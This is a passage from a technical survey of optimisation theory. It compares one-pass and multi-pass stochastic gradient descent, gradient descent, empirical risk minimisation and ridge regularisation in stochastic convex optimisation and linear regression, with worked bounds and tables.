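Machine learning researchers reached the same theorem through online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and an opponent may choose them. In each round the learner chooses weights w_t, then sees the example z_t and incurs the loss f(w_t; z_t). The regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

In 2003, Martin Zinkevich showed that taking a gradient step on each new loss keeps the average regret below a constant times DG/√n when the losses are convex. The proof is almost the same as the one above but needs no expectations. Convexity applies to each loss separately, so the bound holds wherever the examples come from.

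Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, turned such results into guarantees about new data. Their method, online-to-batch conversion, runs an online algorithm once through the training set and returns the average of its weights. If the examples are independent draws from one population, the learner chooses w_t before seeing z_t, so its loss on z_t is an unbiased estimate of the population risk of w_t. The average loss during the run therefore estimates the average risk of all the points, and for a convex loss the risk of the averaged weights is no higher than that average risk.

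Fresh examples are again essential, since weights that have already adapted to z_t would tend to pay too little on it.

The conversion works for any online algorithm, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that its guarantee holds with high probability as well as on average. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the population risk of the averaged weights exceeds the average loss during the pass by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.024, so a learner with an average loss of 0.20 can be fairly sure of a risk below 0.225 without setting any data aside. Nick Littlestone's earlier method, published in 1989, needed a separate validation set to pick the best weights from the run.

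Nemirovski and colleagues brought the original result back to researchers in optimisation. At the time, many of them thought SGD was crude and often performed poorly, and preferred to collect a sample and compute its ERM. The 2009 paper combined long steps, averaging and mirror descent, and compared how many examples each approach needs for a given accuracy and confidence. For one-pass SGD, that number does not depend on the dimension, whereas the best general estimate they had for the ERM grows in proportion to it. Later work confirmed this gap for some convex problems.

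For linear prediction with a limit on the length of the weights, Srebro and Tewari report that the ERM has the same 1/√n rate as SGD, though the constant in its guarantee is four, compared with two for SGD. They add that in practice the ERM still seems to predict better than single-pass SGD.

In *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz (2016) calls one pass of SGD optimal in the worst case but gives a problem where it is far from the best choice. A fraction ε of the examples are rare cases that a classifier can get right only by a narrow margin γ. The ERM needs on the order of 1/ε examples, and SGD needs at least on the order of 1/(γε), whatever its step size. If ε and γ are both 0.01, the ERM needs roughly 100 examples and SGD needs at least roughly 10,000. SGD sees a rare case only about once in every 100 steps, and each one moves the weights only part of the way to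 classifying these cases correctly.

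## Whether a hidden penalty explains SGD's success, 2009 to 2026

On Shalev-Shwartz's learning problem with rare cases, the ERM needs far fewer examples than one pass of SGD. On other convex problems SGD learns, while an ERM can perform poorly however many examples it is trained on, as long as the model has enough weights. Adding a ridge penalty fixes the ERM on many of these problems, so a natural guess is that SGD works because it behaves like an ERM with a hidden penalty. Several theorems published since 2020 test that guess.

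### A weight that no example tests

*Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) showed how an empirical risk minimiser (ERM) can fail. In stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), each example defines a convex loss with slope at most G, the weights lie in a ball, and the learner uses n independent examples to look for weights with low population risk. Linear prediction with a convex loss is a special case. If its inputs and weights are bounded, the training loss is within about 1/√n of the population risk for all weights simultaneously. This property, called uniform convergence, guarantees that the ERM does well. SCO also allows losses that do not come from linear prediction, and uniform convergence fails for some of them.

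In their example, each training example is a list α of d zeros and ones, set by fair coin flips. The loss is

f(w; α) = √(Σ α_i w_i²)

This is the length of w, counting only the weights that the example switches on. It is convex, its slope is at most 1, and the best weights are all zero.

A given weight is off in all n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, so if d = 2ⁿ, the chance that at least one weight is off in all of them is more than 63 per cent. Setting that weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives an ERM, because the training loss is zero. A new example switches the weight on half the time, so the population risk is ½. With ten examples, 1,024 weights are enough for this to happen.

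The one-pass guarantee for SGD covers the problem for any d. It also holds if we replace w by w − x, where x is an unknown centre that SGD has to find. This addresses the concern that the original example looks too easy because SGD usually starts at zero.

Zero is also an ERM here, but the failure does not depend on choosing the wrong ERM. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added 0.01 Σ 2⁻ⁱ(w_i − 1)² to every loss, which gives the training loss exactly one minimiser. If the model has infinitely many weights, there is always a weight that is off in every training example. The added term pulls that weight towards 1, and nothing in the training data counteracts it. The only ERM therefore has a population risk of at least ½, compared with 0.01 for weights of zero.

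### Six weights per example

A model with 2ⁿ weights is unrealistic even for small n. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, produced the failure with only 6n weights.

The construction starts from a large set of unit vectors, any two of which are at least 60 degrees apart. In d dimensions, such a set can contain at least 2^(d/6) vectors. Each example has a random subset of about half of these vectors, and its loss at w is the larger of ½ and the largest inner product between w and a vector in the subset. At w = 0 the loss is always ½, the lowest possible. If w equals one of the vectors, the loss is 1 for examples whose subset contains it and ½ for the rest, so the population risk is ¾.

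With n = d/6 examples, there are at least 2ⁿ directions, and each escapes every example with probability 1/2ⁿ. As before, the chance that at least one escapes is more than 63 per cent. A direction that escapes has a training loss of ½, so it is an ERM, and its excess risk is ¼. For 100 examples, this construction needs 600 weights, while the 2009 construction needs about 10³⁰.

The failure can still occur with smooth losses, although the excess risk in Feldman's smooth version is only 1/128. It can also occur with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which statisticians often use to get models with few non-zero weights.

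Later work showed that the worst-case excess risk of an ERM is of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 examples, and leaving out constants, that is 0.11, compared with 0.01 for SGD.

The zero vector is still a good ERM in Feldman's construction, and Feldman left open whether every ERM could fail with so few weights. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proved that they can. For any number of training examples n, there is a problem with 6n weights in which, with probability at least ½, every model whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. For 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is one millionth.

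It is tempting to tilt Feldman's loss at random, so that zero is no longer the minimum. That fails because the tilts average out equally well in every direction, so they cannot single out a bad direction that depends on the sample. Burla and Livni instead divide the weights into two groups, which they call the message and the code:

- Each example's loss contains a linear term that changes the message weights in a way specific to that example. At the minimum of the training loss, the message weights therefore record which examples are in the training set.
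- The code weights enter through a version of Feldman's loss, so some directions are bad for new examples but harmless on the training set.
- A convex term that is the same for every example links the two groups. It charges for a message that matches a particular sample, and reduces the charge if the code points in a direction which that sample leaves untested.

Minimising the training loss therefore moves the code weights in exactly the direction that the sample fails to test.

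With the parameters Burla and Livni choose, the proof's lower bound on excess risk is below 0.00005 for a loss with slope at most 1. SGD's one-pass upper bound, 1/√n in this setting, falls below that lower bound only after more than 500 million examples. The lower bound does not shrink as n grows, however, so its ratio to SGD's bound grows without limit.

### Why a squared-length penalty works

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that ridge regularisation makes ERM generalise in every SCO problem. It works in their first example because a weight that no training example involves has no effect on the training loss, so any penalty sends it to zero.

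The general proof bounds how far the fitted weights move when one training example changes. With (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the training loss, let u and v be the minimisers before and after one example is replaced.

1. The two penalised losses differ only in the swapped example, which carries a share 1/n of the total. At v, the original penalised loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at most 2G‖u − v‖/n.
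2. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so that excess is at least (λ/2)‖u − v‖².
3. Together these give ‖u − v‖ ≤ 4G/(λn), so the loss on any single example changes by at most 4G²/(λn).

The model therefore does almost as well on new examples as on its training examples, with an expected gap between population risk and training loss of at most 4G²/(λn). The penalty adds at most λD²/2 to the loss, where D is the length of the best weights. With G = D = 1 and 10,000 examples, the sum of these two bounds is smallest at λ ≈ 0.03, where it is also about 0.03. The bound for SGD is 0.01, and both shrink as 1/√n.

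Burla and Livni's loss is strongly convex without a penalty, but only with λ = n^(−3/2). The bound 4G²/(λn) is then 4√n, which is too large to be useful. A penalty strong enough to help, with λ of order 1/√n, raises the training loss above its minimum by up to about 1/√n, far outside the range their theorem covers. Nobody knows whether all models can fail when their training loss is between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2) above the minimum.

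Limiting the length of the weights does not work as well as the penalty. In the 2009 example, the limit has to shrink towards 0 if the unknown centre is at zero, but has to be 1 if the centre is at distance 1, so nobody can set it without knowing how far the centre is from zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that regularisation was the key to learning in SCO, and that SGD also regularises. They cited earlier work showing that one can view Zinkevich's online gradient method as approximately solving the ridge-penalised problem. This view leaves open whether the weights SGD returns minimise some penalised training loss.

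### Two losses that no ridge penalty explains

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, looked for problems where other weights have a strictly lower penalty than SGD's output and a training loss that is no higher. In such problems, SGD's output cannot minimise the loss plus any positive multiple of the penalty.

Their basic example has two weights and two problems, and SGD starts at (0, 0) in both. In the first problem every example has the loss ½(w₂ − 1)². All points with w₂ = 1 minimise it, and SGD moves straight up to (0, 1).

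In the second problem, the minimisers are the points with w₂ = 1 and w₁ ≥ 0. The loss is half the squared distance to the nearest minimiser, using a skewed distance in which a displacement (a, b) has squared length a² + ab + b². The skew pushes SGD to the right as it moves up. Once it is far enough right, it moves straight up. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1).

Both end points minimise both losses. If SGD always chose the minimiser with the lowest penalty R, the first problem would imply that R is no higher at (0, 1) than at (0.19, 1), and the second would imply the reverse, so R would be equal at the two points. But a strongly convex penalty would then be lower halfway between them, and the halfway point also minimises both losses. No strongly convex penalty, including ridge, can therefore describe SGD on both problems.

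Every example in each problem has the same loss, so SGD follows the same path as gradient descent, and the result is about that path and has nothing to do with noise. Dauber and colleagues extended it to almost any penalty fixed in advance. Their conditions mainly exclude tricks such as a penalty on scattered points that SGD never visits.

To address penalties that may depend on the population but not on the sample, Dauber and colleagues used random examples and a model with many separate pairs of weights. Each example pushes a randomly chosen pair in one of two directions. The loss on that pair is then flat, so both outcomes fit the training data equally well. With n examples and steps of about 1/√n, two samples that differ only in these random directions send SGD to points a constant distance apart. A strongly convex penalty has only one minimum among the points that fit equally well, so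 it cannot explain every point SGD reaches, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the population. This construction needs a number of weights proportional to n.

For general penalties the claim is weaker. Dauber and colleagues considered the set of all weights whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than those of SGD's output. They built a problem where, for any penalty, this set is so varied that minimising training loss within it could overfit on some other convex problem. A low penalty alone therefore does not guarantee good predictions, though it might be enough when combined with other facts about the problem.

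Kale and colleagues object that the gaps in these theorems can be vanishingly small. For ridge, the proven gap is proportional to λ, which statisticians normally shrink as the data grow. In the two-weight example, the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² differs between the two end points by about 0.02λ, or less than 0.0002 when λ = 0.01. SGD could miss the exact minimum of a penalised loss and still come very close to it. Ridge also learns at the optimal rate on every problem in these theorems, so showing that SGD differs from ridge does not show that SGD does better.

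### A spurious coordinate

Kale and colleagues proved a stronger theorem by requiring only the population risk to be convex, not the loss on each example. The one-pass proof for SGD still holds under this weaker assumption, so SGD learns at a rate of 1/√n. For every penalty R fixed before seeing the data, they found a problem of this kind in which the excess risk of regularised ERM does not shrink with n.

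In their example the right answer is a, with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. An example consists of a list x of d zeros and ones, set by fair coin flips, and a sign y, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The loss is

f(w; x, y) = y √(Σ x_i (w_i − a_i)²)

The loss on examples with y = +1 is lower for weights near a, and the loss on examples with y = −1 is lower for weights far from it. Averaged over the population, the positive examples outweigh the negative ones, and the risk is 0.2 times the expected value of the square root. The risk is convex, is lowest at a, and lies between 0.1 and 0.2 times the distance from a.

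A position other than the first may happen to be 1 in every training example with y = −1 and 0 in every example with y = +1. Any given position does this with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a model with somewhat more than 2ⁿ weights very probably has such a spurious coordinate. With ten examples, a model with 2,359 weights has a 90 per cent chance of having one. If the weights start at the right answer and the spurious weight is raised to c, the training loss is about −0.4c, because that weight affects the loss only on negative examples. The training loss therefore falls without limit as c grows, while the population risk rises by 0.1c.

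Only a strong ridge penalty can keep the spurious weight small, but a strong penalty also shrinks the first weight, which should be 1. The table shows the weights that minimise the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² when only these two weights can vary and the sample splits in the expected proportions.

| Penalty λ | First weight (should be 1) | Spurious weight (should be 0) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
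| 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.100 |

Leaving every weight at zero gives an excess risk of 0.1, so none of these penalties beats not training at all.

A penalty centred on a would solve this problem, but choosing it requires already knowing the answer. The general proof starts with an arbitrary penalty R and builds a problem on which R fails. For each position j, it finds the lowest value of R among weights close to the vector with a 1 at j and 0 elsewhere. It then puts the right answer at the position where this lowest value is highest. When a spurious coordinate appears in the sample, the lowest value of R near the spurious vector is no higher than near the right answer, and the training loss is lower, about −0.18 compared with 0, so the regularised ERM is never near the right answer. Multiplying R by a strength λ does not change the order,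 so tuning λ on the sample, by cross-validation for example, does not help.

SGD solves this problem if it starts at zero. The spurious weight already has its correct value and its gradient is zero, so only the first weight moves. At each step, that weight rises by η with probability 0.3 and falls by η with probability 0.2 until it reaches 1. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, this takes about 1,000 steps. GD on the training set, also started at zero, leaves the spurious weight at zero and reaches the right answer too, so the example separates SGD from penalised ERMs but does not show that noise helps. Kale and colleagues needed a different construction to separate SGD from GD.

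Kale and colleagues note that modifying Feldman's construction reduces the number of weights needed from exponential in n to a multiple of n. If the number of weights grows only as n to a power of at most 1, a smaller gap remains, with an error of 1/√n for SGD and at best about √(log n/n) for any regularised ERM. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 3.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorem of Kale and colleagues depends on some examples having non-convex losses, since ridge reaches the optimal rate whenever every example's loss is convex. Its losses are also unusual because the loss on an example with y = −1 falls without limit as the weights grow, while squared, absolute and logistic losses never go below zero.

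Kale and colleagues partly answered this using the absolute loss and a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each input coordinate feeds its own hidden unit and one output unit combines them. For a certain distribution of inputs and labels, one pass of SGD has an excess risk of order 1/√n, while the ERM fails with probability 0.9 if there are at least 2ⁿ input coordinates. The result requires the one-to-one first layer. It also covers only the plain ERM, so it does not rule out a penalty that would make the ERM succeed.

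Another objection is that a learner cannot check whether the population risk is convex. Kale and colleagues therefore built a loss that some method can learn for every distribution of the data. In one version, leaving out constants, the excess risk of SGD is at most n^(−1/8) in general and at most 1/√n if the population risk is convex. For every fixed penalty, there is a case with convex population risk in which regularised ERM does no better than n^(−1/4). With 100 million examples, the two bounds for SGD are 0.1 and 0.0001, and the bound for regularised ERM is 0.01.

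SGD's advantage over the ERM disappears if the population risk can have any shape. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) studies all losses with bounded slope on a ball, convex or not. In the worst case, every method needs on the order of d/ε² examples to get within ε of the best risk, and the ERM needs no more. SGD's advantage in these constructions therefore comes from convexity or a similar condition on the population risk, which need not hold for neural networks.

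The theorems rule out a single fixed penalty that explains SGD on all convex problems, but not a penalty for a narrower family, such as linear least squares with more weights than examples, where SGD converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point. They also don't cover most penalties that depend on the training data. If every such penalty were allowed, one could be chosen to match any result and the idea would explain nothing, but a particular formula can still be informative.

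Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived such a formula for SGD that goes through the training set in random order. When the step size is small but not infinitesimal, SGD's average path stays close to gradient flow on the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. With small batches, the penalty's strength is proportional to η/B, the usual measure of noise strength. Because the penalty depends on the training examples through the batch gradients, the theorems of Dauber and Kale do not apply. Smith and colleagues also found that adding the penalty explicitly to the training loss can raise test accuracy when the step size is small.

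## Gradient descent, repeated passes and overfitting, 2016 to 2026

The one-pass guarantee for SGD requires fresh examples, but people usually train on the same examples many times, so theorists needed a different argument for later passes. The usual argument extends the idea behind the ridge proof, which is to measure how much replacing one training example changes the trained model.

### Replacing one training example

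An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most ε. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer applied it to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016).

Stability limits the generalisation gap, the difference between population risk and training loss. Suppose one model trains on a set containing the example z, and a second trains on the same set with z replaced by another draw from the population. The second model did not train on z, so its loss on z is, on average, its population risk. The first model's loss on z is, on average, its training loss. If these two losses never differ by more than ε, the average gap is at most ε.

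Hardt and colleagues compared two SGD runs on training sets that differ in one example. Both runs start at the same point and draw examples in the same order. They assumed that the losses are convex, L-smooth and G-Lipschitz, and that the step size is at most 2/L.

- When both runs draw a shared example, the distance between them cannot grow. Along a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, which lies between −1 and 1 because h is between 0 and L.
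- When they draw the example that differs, each run moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. This happens with probability 1/n at each step.

After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the generalisation gap is at most 2ηG²T/n. Averaging the iterates halves the bound. With G = 1, 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, this halved bound is 0.01 after one pass and 0.1 after ten.

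The proof relies on taking a limited number of small steps, and it also applies to full-batch GD. In GD, the example that differs has weight 1/n in every gradient, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG/n per step, or 2ηGT/n after T steps, as before. This protection therefore doesn't depend on gradient noise.

Adding the training error to the stability bound gives a guarantee for any number of passes. If D is the distance from the starting point to the ERM, the excess risk of averaged SGD is at most

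D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ηTG²/n

At the best step size, this bound is √3 times DG/√n after one pass and falls towards √2 times DG/√n as the passes accumulate. The one-pass guarantee is DG/√n, so extra passes do not improve on it. With D = G = 1, the best total ηT is 0.58√n for one pass and never exceeds 0.71√n, so more passes require shorter steps. For GD on a smooth loss, ηT corresponds to 1/λ in a ridge penalty, so stopping at this total corresponds to a λ of about 1/√n.

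If every loss is also μ-strongly convex, each shared step brings the two runs closer together, and the gap stays below 2G²/(μn) however long SGD runs. Adding a ridge penalty is one way to make the losses strongly convex.

For losses that are smooth but not convex, a step on a shared example can push the runs apart, multiplying their distance by up to 1 + ηL. The order of the examples helps SGD here, because a run usually takes many steps before it first meets the example that differs, and by then its steps have shrunk. GD uses that example from the start. With steps of 1/(Lt) and losses between 0 and 1, Hardt and colleagues' bound for SGD grows as √T/n, while the same calculation for GD gives T/n. After ten passes over 10,000 examples, leaving out constants, the bound is 0.03 for SGD and 10 for GD. But 100,000 steps of size 1/t add up to only about 12, so such a run may not get far in training.

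The Lipschitz assumption excludes the squared loss unless the weights stay in a bounded region. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes the assumption by replacing the Lipschitz constant G with the risks of the points SGD visits. The resulting bounds are tighter when the best model has a low loss.

### Losses with kinks

The proof fails when the loss has a kink. With the loss |w| and η = 0.1, one step moves two runs from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18, even though both runs used the same example.

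Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, limited this growth. For a convex loss, the gradients at two points never push them apart to first order in η. What remains is the squared length of the difference between the two steps, so a shared step adds at most 4η²G² to the squared distance. Over T steps this contributes a distance of order ηG√T, and the bound on the generalisation gap becomes, leaving out constants and taking G = 1,

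η√T + ηT/n

The bound has this form for both GD and multi-pass SGD, and Bassily and colleagues found problems where the distance between runs is this large.

With the usual one-pass choice of η = 1/√n and T = n, the first term equals 1, so the bound is useless. To bring the whole guarantee down to order 1/√n, they took T = n² steps of size n^(−3/2). With 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps of size one millionth, or 10,000 passes over the data.

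One pass of SGD with η = 1/√n still learns every such problem, so an unstable algorithm does not have to overfit. In Bassily and colleagues' example, changing one data point moves the weights far, but all the reachable weights have nearly the same low risk.

### Gradient descent against a single pass

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, turned this instability into overfitting. Their loss has three parts:

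- Each example switches on a random half of the weights, and the loss grows with the length of the negative weights that are on. This is close to the 2009 problem in which an ERM fails.
- A tiny linear term, averaged over the training set, pushes a weight up if no example switches it on, and down otherwise.
- The last part is the largest weight, or zero if no weight is positive.

GD uses the whole training set at once, so its first step makes a weight slightly positive exactly when no training example switches it on. Each later step lowers the largest of these untested weights by η. After T steps, about T of them are close to −η, and GD is about η√T away from its starting point. These weights don't affect the training loss, but a new example switches on about half of them, which adds an amount of order η√T to the population risk. SGD cannot single out these weights in one pass, because no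 example contains information about which weights the remaining examples will leave untested.

GD must also move far enough to fit the pattern in the data, which adds an error of order 1/(ηT) on some problems. Its worst-case excess risk is therefore at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

The product of the two terms is 1/√T for any step size, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at η = T^(−3/4), where each term is T^(−1/4). GD therefore needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε, while SGD needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million steps for GD and 10,000 for SGD, and each GD step also processes the whole training set.

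The difference remains with a ridge penalty. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss predicts well, but GD has to get very close to it to do the same. With a standard schedule of shrinking steps, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order λ + 1/(λ√T), which is again no better than T^(−1/4). Amir and colleagues left open whether another method that uses only gradients of the training loss could need fewer steps.

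In these results, GD needs more steps than SGD but no more examples. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), GD reaches the same 1/√n rate as SGD on the same n examples.

Amir and colleagues' construction needs more than 2ⁿ weights. In 2024, Livni proved the same lower bound with a number of weights proportional to n, so GD with steps of the usual size can need about as many examples as there are weights. Burla and Livni build on Livni's result.

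Kale and colleagues found a problem with a convex population risk on which one pass of SGD has an excess risk of order 1/√n, while averaged GD has an excess risk of at least order n^(−5/12)/log² n with any step size or stopping time. Ignoring constants, the GD bound exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 10⁴⁹, so the theorem establishes a difference in rates but not at any realistic sample size. It also allows individual examples to have non-convex losses. If every example's loss is convex, GD with tiny steps matches SGD.

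### Training for too long

The bound of Bassily and colleagues has a second term, ηT/n, which grows without limit as training continues. For years nobody knew whether GD with very small steps really gets worse in this way. Amir and colleagues showed that it does, but only for training times exponential in n.

Burla and Livni showed it for much shorter runs, using their loss on which every ERM fails, since GD eventually gets close enough to the minimum to fail too. For ηT above √n, they proved that GD's excess risk can be of order

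√(ηT/n^1.5)

With n = 10,000 examples and constants left out, the lower bound is 0.01 at ηT = 100, 0.1 at ηT = 10,000 and 1 at ηT = n^1.5 = 1,000,000. The upper bound, ηT/n, is also 0.01 at ηT = 100 but reaches 1 at ηT = 10,000. It is not known where the worst case lies between these bounds. Below ηT = √n, the earlier results already determine the worst case.

The safe amount of training is therefore about ηT = √n, as in the smooth case. In the worst case GD has to stop early however small its steps are. The result holds for GD that projects its weights back into a ball of radius 1, so keeping the weights within that ball does not remove the need to stop early.

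### Low risk with a poor fit to the training set

Stability arguments assume that an algorithm fits its training data and fits new data about equally well. One pass of SGD can reach low population risk without doing either, which Tomer Koren, Roi Livni, Yishay Mansour and Uri Sherman called benign underfitting in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022). They showed that after one pass with η = 1/√n, the training loss can be a constant amount above its minimum while the excess population risk is only of order 1/√n.

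Their construction needed a number of weights exponential in n. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to about n log n. In their version, each example penalises movement in certain directions, and a new example penalises any given direction with a probability of about 1/n². But there are so many directions that one of them is very probably penalised by all of the first n/16 examples and by none of the later ones.

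SGD barely moves during the first examples, then moves in a direction that none of the remaining examples reverses. The final weights do badly on a sixteenth of the training set but well on almost every new example, so the training loss is higher than the population risk, which is the opposite of overfitting.

The generalisation gap is large here, so no bound on the gap can explain why one pass of SGD works. The result also shows that SGD differs from ridge regularisation of the usual strength, because a ridge penalty with λ of order 1/√n keeps the training loss within about 1/√n of its minimum, while SGD's training loss can be much higher.

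### The second pass

Vansover-Hager and colleagues then asked what happens to the population risk if SGD, tuned for one pass, simply continues. They found that for losses with kinks, one more pass can be enough to ruin the model. From the end of the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

where T counts all the steps taken. The matching upper bound has the extra term ηT/n, which stays small unless training is very long. With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the term η√T is √2, so the error no longer shrinks as n grows. The lower bound holds for any order of the examples, whether or not SGD reshuffles them between passes, and whether it returns the last point or an average over the last part of the run. The number of weights is only a multiple of n.

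During the first pass, SGD in this construction stays almost at its starting point, but tiny changes in the weights record which examples it has used. By the second pass, this record covers the whole training set, and the gradients can steer SGD in a direction that half of all new examples penalise but no training example does. The remaining steps use only training examples, so they don't correct the error, whereas about half of the fresh examples in the first pass would have pushed SGD back.

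The formula is the same as for GD, so the best step size is again T^(−3/4) and the best rate T^(−1/4). The table gives both for 10,000 examples, leaving out constants.

| Passes | Best step size | Worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Someone who plans two passes should therefore use a step size about 17 times smaller than for one pass, and still gets a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee returns to its one-pass level only after n passes.

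The harm in the construction can be small. For 34 passes or more, the proof guarantees only that the excess risk is at least about 0.00004, and SGD's one-pass bound falls below that only with billions of examples. The theorem shows that no general guarantee of order 1/√n still holds after a second pass, but it does not show that a typical problem gets worse. Kale and colleagues gave a multi-pass version of SGD that is never worse than one pass in the worst case and does much better on some problems. It uses a validation set, which can help detect when further passes stop helping.

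### Fresh examples or random updates

Updates in the second pass are as random as those in the first, since each uses one example and the noise is about the same size. But the examples have already been used, so the step E[g_t | past] = ∇F(w_t) in the one-pass proof no longer holds.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also studied SGD that draws an example at random from the whole training set at every step. Its gradient noise is independent from step to step and has mean zero, but this version can still overfit in the same way once it has drawn every example. That takes about n log n steps, or 92,000 steps for 10,000 examples.

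GD on the population risk has no gradient noise, yet it never overfits, and the one-pass guarantee covers it too. Noise does not prevent overfitting when the examples are not fresh. SGD's advantage over GD on the training set in these theorems therefore comes from using each example once. GD on the training set has no comparable first pass, because its first step already depends on every example.

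### Smooth losses

The sudden deterioration in the second pass happens only if the loss has kinks, or curves so sharply that a step of size η jumps across the bend. If the curvature never exceeds 2/η, the bound of Hardt and colleagues applies, and it worsens gradually with more passes. With 10,000 examples, η = 0.01 and D = G = 1, the bound on excess risk is 0.02 after one pass, 0.028 after two and 0.11 after ten.

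That bound still grows without limit as training continues. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2024), in *Convex SGD*, proved one that does not, for smooth convex losses with the weights kept in a bounded region. With a step size of 1/√t at step t, the generalisation gap after T steps is at most of order 1/√T + √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. Early stopping is therefore unnecessary for controlling the gap when there are many more examples than weights.

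The proof replaces the whole training set instead of one example. SGD on one sample is the same as SGD on a second sample with an error added to every gradient. If both samples are large and come from the same population, that error is at most of order √(d/n) everywhere in the region, so the first run also does well on the second sample. The argument allows the noise variance to be zero, so the theorem also covers GD.

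The theorem is useful only when d is small relative to n. With 10,000 examples and 100 weights, √(d/n) is 0.1, which is better than the stability bound after more than about ten passes at η = 0.01. With a million weights it is 10, too large to be useful. Some dependence on d is unavoidable. Hendrickx and Olshevsky constructed smooth convex problems in which, for any fixed n and enough weights, the training loss very probably has a single minimiser. That minimiser has an expected generalisation gap of at least 1/8, so any method that converges to it overfits, with or without noise.

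There is a gap between these two bounds for models that have more weights than examples and train for many passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list the worst-case population risk of multi-pass SGD on smooth losses as an open problem.

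## SGD, gradient descent and ridge compared in linear regression, 2021 to 2026

A worst-case theorem describes the hardest problem in a large class, which may look nothing like the problems people solve in practice. In the constructions where GD or a second pass of SGD fails, for example, a harmful direction is hidden among a great many weights. Worst-case bounds can also be too coarse to distinguish two methods. For smooth convex losses, the usual stability bound is the same for GD and multi-pass SGD, but Zou, Wu and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in a simulated least-squares problem with 256 weights and 128 examples (*Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, 2022).

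Linear regression allows a finer comparison because GD, SGD and ridge all have explicit formulas. Theorists can bound the risk on each problem to within a constant factor, even when the weights outnumber the examples. They usually assume that each target is x·w* plus independent noise of variance σ². Let h_i be the average squared size of an input along direction i, with the directions ordered from largest h_i to smallest. These numbers, called the spectrum, are the curvatures of the population risk, so an error of e in the weight along direction i adds h_i e² to the excess risk, up to a factor of ½.

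### The directions that SGD fits

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, proved such a bound for one pass of SGD with a constant step size and iterate averaging. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*, did the same for the last iterate when the step size shrinks geometrically, which is closer to how people train. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, use a version in which SGD halves its step size after every N = n/ln n examples. If η is the initial step size, the expected excess risk is, apart from constant factors,

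Σ h_i (w*_i)² r_i² + σ²D/N

Here r_i is the fraction of the true weight in direction i that SGD has not yet learned, which is the product of 1 − η_t h_i over all steps. D is the effective dimension:

D = (number of directions with h_i above 1/(ηN)) + (ηN)² × (sum of h_i² over the other directions)

D follows from the early-stopping filters. SGD fits nearly all of a direction whose curvature h_i is above the cut-off 1/(ηN), and below the cut-off the fraction it fits falls in proportion to h_i. The noise it picks up in a direction is proportional to the square of that fraction, so a direction with a tenth of the cut-off curvature counts in D as a hundredth of a direction. The bound is tight as long as the signal is not much stronger than the noise in the targets.

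Suppose h_i = 1/i² for infinitely many directions, σ² = 1 and n is about 9,100, so that N is 1,000. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Initial step size | Cut-off 1/(ηN) | Effective dimension | Variance term | Bias if every true weight is 1 | Bias if only the first true weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 12.9 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0037 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
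| 0.001 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.018 |

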